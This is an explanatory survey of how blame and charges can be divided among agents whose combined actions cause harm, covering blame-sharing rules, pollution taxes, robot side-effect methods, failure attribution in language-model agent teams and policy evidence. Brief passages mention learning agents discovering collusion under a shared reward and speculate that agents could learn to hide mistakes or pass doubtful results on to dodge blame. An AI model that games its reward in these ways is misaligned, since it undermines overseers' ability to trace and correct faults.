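Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Suppose a door opens only if two robots both push it, and neither does. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets half the blame. Now robot 1 starts pushing. The door stays shut, so performance hasn't changed, and performance monotonicity requires robot 1's blame to stay at half. But robot 2 could now open the door by pushing too, and robot 1 could do nothing more to help, so invariance requires robot 1's blame to be zero.

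The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity, so using it as a training signal can punish an agent for doing better. Suppose the best possible return for two agents is 10, but agent 2 is careless. Agent 1 can follow an ambitious plan, which returns 3 with agent 2 and would return 10 with a good partner, or a cautious plan, which returns 4 with agent 2 and would return 5 with a good partner. Agent 1's Shapley blame is 0.5 for the ambitious plan and 2.5 for the cautious one, even though the cautious plan returns more with agent 2.

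Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this effect in a grid world where one agent could override another's moves. That agent planned its interventions using a model of its partner. Its blame under the Shapley value was not lowest when that model was correct.

The alternative they call marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have saved by changing only its own policy. This never punishes improvement, but it can assign too much blame or none. In one of their tests, four agents earn a reward at each step if at least m of them choose a certain action, but none of them chooses it. The rules' definitions give the following totals.

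| Total blame as a share of the loss | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

Marginal contribution is zero whenever two agents have to change together, for the same reason that the difference charge is zero in the dumping example. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every subset of the other agents equal weight. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new rule, average participation. For each subset of the agents, it divides the loss that subset could have avoided equally among the members that matter to the outcome, then averages over all subsets. It never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves most of the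 loss unassigned when many agents have to change at once.

A planner that has to estimate the agents' policies can also blame an agent for behaviour it may not have shown. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a requirement, named after the jurist William Blackstone, that uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame. The planner can meet it by calculating the agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest figure. In their experiments, blame based on a single best estimate of the policies was typically too high for some agents. The lowest figure was never too high, but the total blame assigned fell as uncertainty grew.

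### Harm whose authors nobody can observe

All these rules require the planner to know what each agent did. Often it can measure only the result, as when fertiliser from many farms reaches one river. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, an early version of an article that appeared in 1988, proposes charging every suspected polluter according to the pollution in the water. If the measured level is X and the target is T, polluter i pays

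tᵢ(X − T), plus a fixed penalty kᵢ if X is above T

When the pollution level X is below the target T, the first term is negative, so the polluter receives a subsidy. The regulator can use this term, the fixed penalty, or both. Even the fixed penalty encourages extra care if X depends partly on the weather, because each reduction by a polluter lowers the chance that X exceeds T.

On the lake, the planner could set T = 7 and t = 7 for both factories. Each factory then has the same incentive as under a price of 7 per unit, so both choose their best levels and pay nothing. Holmström's theorem does not apply because each factory pays for the whole of any increase. If one factory adds a unit, each owes 7, so together they pay 14 for about 7 of harm.

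The regulator needs to monitor only the water, and farmers can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, such as not spreading fertiliser before it rains. Setting the rates is harder. According to Segerson, the regulator has to estimate the cost of cutting pollution, the damage pollution does, and how each polluter's efforts affect the water. Charging every agent the full harm X²/2 is also a charge of this kind, but to set it the planner needs to know only the harm function and the total.

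Subsidies give the agents a reason to collude. If both factories shut down, each receives 49, for a total of 98, compared with 63.5 at the best levels. Welfare would then be 0 instead of 39. The planner can remove this incentive by paying no subsidies below the target.

### Laboratory tests of group charges

Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four charges of this type on groups of people. An earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that group incentives would fail without costly monitoring or competition between teams. Spraggon found that some of the charges brought the group total to the target, but none made individuals comply, so people who chose the best action could still face heavy fines.

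Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, gives detailed results for the version with a linear tax and subsidy. Six people each chose a number x in each of 25 rounds and earned

25 − 0.002(x_max − x)² − 0.3(X − 150)

where X is the group's total and x_max is the number that pays a subject most without the charge. Whatever the others do, a subject earns most by choosing 75 less than x_max. In some groups, everyone had an x_max of 100 and a best choice of 25. In others, three "large" subjects had 125 and a best choice of 50, while three "small" ones had 75 and a best choice of 0. Without the charge, selfish subjects in either kind of group would choose a total of 600.

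| What subjects knew | Total, identical subjects | Efficiency | Total, unequal subjects | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoffs | 151 | 89% | 197 | 80% |
| Their own payoffs and the size of the group | 175 | 87% | 175 | 82% |
| Everyone's payoffs | 158 | 96% | 170 | 85% |

Efficiency is the share of the possible welfare gain that the group achieved. Each figure averages only three groups, and the sessions where subjects knew everyone's payoffs took place at a different university. Comparisons between the rows are therefore uncertain, but the large fall from 600 is clear in every case.

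Individual subjects made large errors that don't show in the totals. Large subjects averaged 35 to 42 instead of 50, and small ones averaged 18 to 31 instead of 0. These errors lower welfare even when the total is right. If everyone in an unequal group chose 25, the total would be 150, as intended, but efficiency would be 89%. The errors also shifted money between subjects. When they knew the size of the group or everyone's payoffs, large subjects took home about $7 to $8, and small ones about $13 to $14. Some large subjects went bankrupt. Spraggon (2003), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, also found that unequal groups can reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency.

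The subjects in these groups could have gained by colluding. If six identical subjects all choose 0, each earns 50 per round, compared with 13.75 at the best choices. The average totals show that the groups did not manage this. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) also found emissions close to the best level under both a linear and a nonlinear tax when subjects could not communicate. Changing the pollution level at which the tax begins did not affect average emissions, although Suter and colleagues found that it increased the losses from individual variation. Learning agents have far more rounds in which to discover collusion, and the refineries in the permit auction did discover it when they shared a reward.

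### Training on one team penalty

The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a penalty that every agent receives in full whenever the group does harm. The designer needs no attribution rule, and at the best outcome each agent has the right incentive. But each agent's penalty also varies with what the others do. If six agents vary their activity independently and by similar amounts, only about a sixth of the variance in a linear team penalty comes from any one agent's choices, so each agent has to average over many episodes to find its own effect. This is why Wolpert and Tumer's agents learned more slowly from a common reward than from the difference reward.

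Spraggon's subjects had only 25 rounds, so their individual errors may partly reflect the same difficulty. More training could reduce such errors in learning agents, but it would not help with overdetermined harm. In the dumping example, the damage is 30 whether two or three agents dump, so no penalty based on the damage alone gives a single agent a reason to stop. If the designer can measure the amount of waste and charges every agent 6 for each load in the water, dumping costs an agent 6 and gains it 5, so nobody dumps. Welfare is then 0, which is below the best outcome of 5 but much better than −15.

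### Agents that cannot pay

Liability deters an agent only up to the amount it can lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. If people or firms cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, they take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this problem among four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

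Penalties for learning agents can be limited in a similar way. Designers often clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, and an agent whose episode ends after an accident has no later rewards to lose. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution that lowers the agent's reward by 5 units would prevent it. The expected harm is 10 units, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the penalty is capped at 100 units, the expected penalty is only 1 unit and the agent skips the precaution.

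The same limit weakens the usual remedy for harms that the planner cannot always trace, which is to multiply the penalty. If the planner identifies the cause only a quarter of the time, it should charge four times the harm, but this larger penalty reaches the limit sooner.

One agent's inability to pay can also affect the others. Suppose agent 2 on the lake has nothing to lose and runs at 9. Under a proportional split, agent 1 pays only its own share, runs at 3.75 and keeps about 14. Under joint liability, it also has to cover agent 2's share, so it does better to shut down, provided idle agents owe nothing. Alternatively, agent 1 could ignore the charge, run at 12, earn 72 and lose everything it owns.

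| What agent 1 can lose | Welfare, proportional split | Welfare, joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 58 | −108 | −108 |
| Between 58 and 72 | −2.8 | −108 |
| More than 72 | −2.8 | 0 |

In the middle range, joint liability makes agent 1 owe so much that it, too, acts as if it had nothing to lose. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule is always better when agents' assets are limited.

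Shavell lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and charging whoever controls an agent that cannot pay. Corrective taxes also avoid much of the problem, because they can be based on the expected harm. In the example with the 1% risk, the designer can charge 10 every time the agent acts without the precaution, which is well below the limit of 100. But the designer has to know the probability of the accident in advance, which it does not need to know under liability.

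## Tests of attribution methods on learning agents

In the lake and dumping examples, the planner knew what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. In practice, the planner must infer this from a model of the harm or a record of the agents' behaviour. Robotics researchers have tested whether a program can divide a known harm among robots so that they learn to avoid it. Researchers studying teams of language-model agents have tested whether a program can identify the agent at fault from the log of a failed task.

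### How RECON assigns blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do little or no harm alone but do harm together. One warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble, but several at once block the corridor for people. Their method, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), has four steps:

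1. Each agent plans alone and finds the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty, which is the harm these policies do together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, nothing changes.
3. A "blame resolver" divides the penalty in each joint state among the agents.
4. Each agent plans again, with its share of the blame as a second objective.

In step 4, the designer sets how much task reward an agent may give up, and the agent picks the plan with the least blame within that limit. With a limit of zero, a robot takes a harmless route if it is just as good for the task, but it won't take one extra step to prevent a large harm. RECON would then change nothing on the lake, because each factory has only one level that maximizes its own benefit.

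The resolver assigns blame to the agent's own state, such as carrying a large shelf in a corridor. A robot therefore replans as if carrying the shelf there were harmful, whether or not other robots are present. This lets each agent plan separately, which keeps the method workable for large groups.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the monitor already has a model of the harm, either built in or learned from human feedback, so their experiments test how to divide a known harm but don't test how to detect one.

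### What the blame formula rewards

Let H be the harm in the current joint state, and let Hᵢ be the lowest harm agent i could have brought about with the other agents held fixed. To find Hᵢ, the resolver varies only features that affect the harm and that agent i controls, such as the shelf it is carrying. It considers only states that the agents could actually reach. Agent i's weight and blame are

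bᵢ = ½ (H* + ε + H − Hᵢ)

Bᵢ = H × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here ε is a small number and H* is a normalising constant, taken below as the largest possible joint penalty. An agent lowers its weight by leaving less of the harm it could have avoided. The shares add up to H, so the rule is budget-balanced like the Shapley value, but it needs only one comparison per agent instead of one for every subset. LiRA instead learns its shares from their effect on welfare.

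The constant prevents a division by zero when no single agent could have reduced the harm, but it also makes the shares more equal. An agent that could have prevented all the harm gets at most about twice the blame of an agent that could have prevented none of it. If two agents in a group of 25 could each have prevented the largest possible harm and the other 23 could have prevented none of it, those 23 would together receive 85% of the blame.

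In the lake example, the largest harm is 220.5. At activity levels of 5 and 2, RECON's formula gives factory 1 a share of 12.5 and factory 2 a share of 12.0, whereas a proportional split gives them 17.5 and 7. Used as a charge, the formula would therefore work much like an equal split, which produced the lowest welfare of the liability rules compared there.

It also narrowly fails in the dumping example, where each of three agents gains 5 by dumping and 30 of damage occurs if at least two dump. If all three dump, each is charged 10 and ends with −5. If one stops, the other two are charged 12 each, but the one that stopped is still charged 6 and ends with −6, so it does better to keep dumping. Under the Shapley value, it would be charged nothing after stopping.

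### Simulations

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps for each:

- **Salp.** Underwater robots, modelled on sea creatures called salps, collect chemical samples. Several robots carrying samples near coral can damage it.
- **Overcooked.** Robots cook soup while a fifth of the group cleans. Harm occurs when they bring food near smelly bins.
- **Warehouse.** Robots carry shelves, and large ones block narrow corridors.

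They compared it with a difference charge and with a considerate reward, which is based on the method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. With the considerate reward, each agent treats the others as part of the environment.

In one set of runs with 25 agents, the share that replanned varied from 10% to 100%, starting with the agents that had the most blame. RECON reduced the harm without changing most of the agents' policies. In some cases, harm remained even when every agent replanned, because the agents would not sacrifice their tasks. In another set, half the agents replanned and the total number of agents varied. RECON left less harm than either alternative in all three settings.

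Two other versions of RECON use supervised learning to estimate blame for states the resolver has not evaluated. One of them also trains on the alternative states used to calculate blame. Both versions also reduced harm but took longer to run.

| Minutes to solve a problem with 100 agents | Salp | Overcooked | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference charge | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 |
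| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 |
| RECON extended to new states | 5.5 | 254.4 | 16.1 |
| The same, trained on alternative states too | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 |

Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

### Two physical robots

The researchers also ran the salp task with two wheeled robots, using the version of RECON with the most training data. The robots could not avoid all harm on the map.

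| Method | Share of states that were harmful |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40.3% ± 5.4 |
| Difference charge | 38.9% ± 6.7 |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% ± 4.8 |
| RECON | 10.3% ± 5.3 |

RECON's advantage is several times the spread between runs. The difference charge did not improve on no correction by more than that spread. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that the considerate reward did worse because joint penalties are smaller when there are few agents, so each agent is less cautious.

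### Does the penalty favour RECON?

The joint penalty in the simulations grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds very little. This probably puts the difference charge at a disadvantage in large groups, but that is an inference from the formula, since the researchers did not test other penalties. If N robots do ln(N + 1) of harm, the amounts are as follows.

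| Robots in the corridor | Total harm | Difference charge for each | Equal share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 3.26 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Suppose ten robots are in the corridor and a detour costs each of them 0.2. If all ten took it, they would lose 2.0 in total and prevent 2.40 of harm. But a robot that leaves on its own reduces its difference charge by only 0.10, which is less than the detour costs, so all ten stay. An equal share of 0.24, charged only to robots in the corridor, would make them leave. The difference charge has the same weakness here as with overdetermined harm, because most of the benefit comes only when many agents change together.

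The flattening is a poor explanation for the two-robot result, because with two robots the difference charge is only about a quarter smaller than an equal share. Also, if the agents put their tasks first, even a small charge should be enough to decide between two equally good routes. RECON's extension to new states may account for some of the gap, since the difference-charge baseline appears to lack one.

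The printed penalty is also logarithmic, so one robot always does at least half as much harm as two, which conflicts with the assumption that a robot does almost no harm alone. If a lone robot did no harm, each robot in a pair would face a difference charge equal to the whole harm, which is more than RECON would charge either of them. A fairer comparison would include harms that rise slowly at first and then steeply.

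### Finding the agent behind a failed task

Teams of language-model agents keep long written records of what they do, but usually no formula connects their actions to the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could read such a record and find the mistake. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

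Showing the model the whole record at once worked best for identifying the agent that made the decisive error. It was right 53.5% of the time, while random guesses would average about 21%. Going through the record one step at a time worked best for identifying the step. It was right 14.2% of the time, while random guesses would average about 12%. In the longest records, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero. The methods did better in aggregate, as all three correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

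Newer methods first reconstruct how information passed between the agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On Who&When, it identified both the agent and the exact step more accurately than the seven other methods tested. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and selects the steps that contributed to it. Luo, Ling and Fang also used a benchmark of much longer records, averaging 156 steps.

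*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to rank the steps. Both papers tested these models on naturally occurring failures and on Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted an error.

| Failures | Tested by | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
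| Who&When | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Long records | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Other natural failures | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
| Other natural failures | Jin and colleagues | – | 27.0–35.7% |
| Inserted errors, 300 records | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Inserted errors | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |
| Inserted errors | Jin and colleagues | – | 91.4% |

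Better models account for only part of the progress. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step 28.3% of the time when Luo and colleagues showed it the whole record at once, and 46.2% of the time when it used their method.

Results on inserted errors are weak evidence of how well a method handles ordinary failures. Duan and colleagues' method, which relies on the words and character patterns in each step, scored 90.9% on inserted errors but 27.1% on natural ones. Inserting an error may leave traces in the text that a trained model can detect without identifying why the task failed.

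When a method names a step and blames whichever agent acted there, its accuracy at naming the agent is always at least as high as its accuracy at naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. This may be enough to decide which agent to charge, but if the penalty is attached to the wrong action, the agent learns to avoid the wrong thing.

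### A decisive error is not a share of the harm

In Who&When, a decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, the earliest counts. The result is the name of one agent, but a charge also needs an amount. The definition doesn't suit harms like the lake's, which build up from many units of activity and have no single step to correct.

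Blaming only the earliest error can also remove a useful incentive. Suppose one agent misreads a number and a second agent, the checker, lets it through. Correcting either mistake would have saved the task, but the first agent gets all the blame. A charge based on this attribution would give the checker no reason to check. The Shapley value would divide the harm equally between them, while under the difference charge, each would bear the full harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps contributing to one failure.

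The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are correct too, so an early error counts even if another agent would have ruined the task anyway. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step. Under this definition, if two agents make separate fatal mistakes, the task still fails when only one is corrected, so neither mistake is decisive. The difference charge is zero for the same reason when a harm has more than one sufficient cause.

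The labels are expert judgements about what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished record cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and run it again.

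Such replays can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and at a rate of 20% they differed in 20 states. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it made every run match. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. A designer who calculates a difference charge by rerunning a simulator also needs to compare restored runs with the original, or the charge may include random differences that the agent did not cause.

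### What wrong blame does to incentives

Suppose an action earns an agent 20 and does 30 of harm to others. If the planner charges the right agent only 60% of the time, a charge of 30 averages 18, which is less than the agent earns, so it still takes the action. The planner has to raise the charge to 30/0.6 = 50, as it does for harms it cannot always trace.

A larger charge makes innocent agents pay more when the planner names the wrong agent, but not when it fails to trace a harm and charges nobody. With five agents, and mistakes spread evenly over the four innocent ones, each innocent agent's expected payment for this harm rises from 3 to 5. Innocent agents keep paying even if the charge works, because agents still do harm while exploring and when an action is worth more than the harm it does.

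| Chance of charging the right agent | Charge needed per unit of harm | Innocent agents pay, per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 72% | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 52% | 1.92 | 0.92 |
| 20%, a random guess among five | 5 | 4 |

The 72% and 52% rows roughly match the results on Who&When and on the long records, respectively. In the last row, the expected payments are the same as if the planner charged all five agents the full harm. Attribution that is right 60% of the time is therefore much better than a team penalty, at least in what innocent agents pay.

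An innocent agent that cannot avoid these payments has no reason to change its behaviour, although they make its reward noisier. But if the planner blames only agents that are present, an agent that earns less than 5 by taking part does better by staying away, and the group loses that agent's work.

Wrong blame weakens deterrence further when an incident will happen whatever the agent does, because an agent that behaves well may still be charged for what another did. Deterrence depends on the difference between the agent's chance of being charged when guilty and its chance when innocent. If these are 60% and 10%, the planner has to double the intended penalty. Multiplying it by 1.67 would be enough only if innocent agents were never charged.

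Average accuracy can also hide large differences between agents. If the planner catches one agent 90% of the time and another 30%, the average is 60%. Multiplying both charges by 1.67 to correct for that average raises the first agent's expected charge to 1.5 times the harm it causes, but the second agent's to only half of its harm.

Attribution may become less accurate once agents learn from rewards that include the charge. The benchmarks use records from agents that had no reason to hide their mistakes. If the planner tends to blame the agent whose work makes an error visible, the others could learn to pass doubtful results along.

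A planner can reduce the charges on innocent agents by naming nobody when it is least certain who caused the harm. Suppose it then names the right agent 50% of the time, the wrong one 10%, and nobody 40%. The charge has to rise to twice the harm, but innocent agents pay only 0.2 per unit of harm instead of 0.67. The rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues named after Blackstone has a similar effect, since uncertainty can only lower an agent's blame. The customer-service system described in *CARE* (2026) labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause. This prevents training from teaching the model to work around a broken tool.

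Attribution can also be useful when no agent is charged. Deng and colleagues passed their method's diagnoses to a system that writes instructions for agents based on past runs. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to bad instructions, but the designer can test them before using them.

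## Evidence from pollution taxes, permit markets, fishing quotas and liability law

Governments have used charges, permits, quotas and liability for decades, leaving a long record of how people and firms respond to them. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without these policies, so most compare people or firms subject to a policy with similar ones that were not, before and after it began. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the wrong answer if the two groups' outcomes would have changed differently even without the policy.

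### Carbon taxes and carbon markets

The world has more than 70 carbon taxes and carbon permit markets. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations covering 21 schemes. On average, emissions were an estimated 10.4% lower than they would have been without a carbon price. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates this average. Among the roughly 30% of estimates with enough statistical power, the average reduction was 6.8%.

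The risk of bias was judged medium or high in 46% of the studies, often because the comparison group was unsuitable or another policy began at the same time. Excluding these studies hardly changed the average, but it changed the figures for some schemes by up to 5 percentage points.

Schemes with higher prices did not achieve larger reductions. These are the estimates before the correction for publication bias.

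| Scheme | Average price per ton | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in the northeastern US | $3 | about −21% |
| Chinese pilot markets | below $8 | −13.1% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | −5.4% |
| EU permit market | $20 | −7.3% |

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cutting emissions is cheaper in China and that fewer other policies there had already made polluters cut them. The US scheme began at about the same time as the shale boom, which made natural gas much cheaper. Within a single scheme, a higher price should still reduce emissions further. Earlier reviews found that a 1% increase in fuel prices lowers fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

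The reviewers also found that the choice between a tax and a permit market explained little of the differences. This does not contradict Weitzman's comparison of prices and caps, because the evaluations measured only emissions, while his comparison concerns welfare when the planner's estimates are wrong. The evidence about high prices is limited, since fewer than ten studies cover schemes with an average price above $30.

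### Sweden's carbon tax

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, a year after it extended value-added tax to petrol and diesel. *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2019) estimated the effect on transport emissions by comparing Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", an average of other wealthy countries weighted to resemble Sweden before the taxes. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions were almost 11% lower than synthetic Sweden's, a reduction of about 2.5 million tons a year.

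The two taxes took effect so close together that the comparison can't separate their effects. Andersson separated them using estimates of how drivers respond to each part of the fuel price, and attributed about 6 percentage points to the carbon tax. An earlier version, *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions* (2015), put the figure at 4.9.

Drivers cut their petrol use about three times as much in response to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the market price. One reason, Andersson told the American Economic Association, is that taxes rarely come down again, while drivers may expect a higher market price to fall next week.

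The main doubt is whether the result could be chance. To test this, Andersson repeated the analysis for each comparison country as if it had introduced the tax. Among the 15 countries, Sweden departed furthest from its synthetic version, relative to how well the two had matched beforehand. *Reproduction and replication analyses of Andersson (2019)* confirmed both the 10.9% estimate and this ranking. If the tax had no effect, Sweden would still have a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of ranking first, which is the lowest probability this test can give with 15 countries.

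### New York's congestion charge

Since January 5, 2025, most car drivers entering Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day have paid a $9 toll, once a day. The toll resembles a Pigouvian tax on the delay that each driver causes others. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh et al., 2025) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a synthetic version built from other US cities, and found that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%.

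The first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), covered only the toll's first two months and estimated a 15% increase in speeds. Average weekday speeds had risen 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, but traffic also moves faster in other cities in January and February. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that seasonal change to the toll.

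Most of the benefit went to drivers who never paid the toll, because roads leading to the zone became faster and far more people use these roads for other trips than to enter the zone. In another version of the paper, Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week in total, mainly through small time savings on trips without a toll. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compared places on either side of the toll boundary. Car traffic fell by about 21% near the boundary, and ambulances arrived 63 to 70 seconds sooner.

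Researchers disagree about the effect of New York City's congestion toll on air quality. A Cornell University study, reported by Smart Cities Dive in December 2025, found that peak levels of fine particles inside the zone were 22% below a modelled projection. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) used a full year of measurements and a control site beside a motorway where planners expected no change in traffic. It found no significant effect on fine particles or the other pollutants it measured.

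The Health Department's result is more consistent with where the particles come from. Traffic accounts for about 14% of the city's fine particles, so a 10% fall in traffic would reduce them by only about 1.4%. Peaks beside busy streets could fall by more than this, but a 22% fall is more than the city would get from removing every vehicle. The toll reduced congestion, but an air-quality sensor would have been a poor way to detect that. A designer who uses one measure of harm to stand for another can face the same problem.

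### The US market for sulphur dioxide permits

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage people's lungs. In 1990, the US Congress created a permit market to cut power plants' emissions to half their 1980 level. Plants could trade permits or save them for later years. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while coal-fired plants generated 25% more electricity. Nearly every plant complied with the rules. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and the fine for each ton without a permit was $2,000, several times the usual price of a permit.

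The before-and-after figure overstates the permit market's effect. After the government deregulated railways, shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the Midwest became much cheaper, so some plants would have switched to it even without a cap. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two thirds to the permit market.

Estimates of the savings from trading also vary widely, from 15% to 90% of the cost of more rigid rules. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, used the choices that 761 generating units made in 2002 to predict their costs under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. They estimate that the market saved about $200 million that year, far less than earlier forecasts of $784 million to $1.9 billion. They consider this a lower bound, because it covers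 one year and leaves out the value of saving permits for later.

### French manufacturers in the EU market

The EU permit market began in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Whether a firm has to take part depends partly on the capacity of each of its sites. A firm with a 25-megawatt boiler at one site and a 5-megawatt boiler at another is in the market, while a firm with a 15-megawatt boiler at each of two sites is not.

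*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) matches 149 French manufacturers regulated under the EU Emissions Trading System with similar unregulated ones in the same industries. Relative to their matches, the regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and 16% in 2008–2012, with no detectable fall in output or employment.

The researchers attribute the drop in emissions to firms buying cleaner equipment. Suppose a new furnace costs 100 and saves 8 a year in fuel. A firm that wants its money back within ten years won't buy it. If the furnace also saves 5 a year in permits, the firm will buy it. Each unit of output then takes less fuel to make, so emissions fall, and the firm has no reason to produce less.

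The matching was imperfect, as regulated firms emitted about two and a half times as much as their matches before the market began. The two groups' emissions had moved in parallel until 2005, which supports the comparison but can't prove that they would have stayed parallel through the 2008 recession. Results from other countries are mixed. Studies cited by Colmer and colleagues found lower emissions among regulated firms in Norway but not in Germany.

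### Fishing quotas

In many fisheries, the regulator sets a yearly limit on the catch and divides it into quotas that boats can trade. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared 121 fisheries that had adopted such quotas with about 11,000 that had not, using catch records from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, fisheries with tradable quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

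Catches are an unreliable guide to the number of fish. If a regulator sharply cuts the catch limit to protect a stock, the catch falls and the fishery can look as if it has collapsed. Better equipment can also keep the catch steady while the stock shrinks. Regulators also did not choose fisheries for quotas at random. Costello and colleagues adjusted for some of the differences between fisheries, but those with good scientific advice and effective policing may be more likely to adopt quotas and less likely to collapse.

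In *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of capping the catch from the effect of dividing that cap into shares. For each of 345 fish stocks, they compared how heavily boats fished it with the regulator's target.

| How the regulator limits fishing | Stocks fished too heavily |
|---|---|
| Limits on effort, such as days at sea | 41% |
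| One cap for the whole fleet | 13% |
| A cap divided into individual shares | 9% |

Most of the difference in the table is between fisheries with a cap and fisheries without one. Individual shares kept the catch closer to the cap from year to year, but the researchers found no evidence that either kind of cap increased the number of fish. Results varied more between regions than between methods, so the table may partly reflect where each method is common.

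When a fishing fleet shares a single cap, each boat hurries to catch fish before the others use up the limit. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied 39 US fisheries and found that dividing the cap into individual shares slowed this race. A shared cap in Harvest would create the same incentive to rush, since an agent that waits for apples to regrow may find that the others have used up the group's allowance.

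### Liability and bankruptcy

Liability theory predicts that firms take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they might do. Oil wells are a good test because the owner has to seal each well when it stops producing, and the state has to do it if the owner has gone bankrupt. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds guaranteeing the clean-up of their wells.

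A bond turns a possible future debt into a cost the firm pays now. If sealing a well costs $10,000 and the firm has a 10% chance of abandoning it, the bond's issuer needs to charge at least $1,000. Issuers charge more to firms with bad records.

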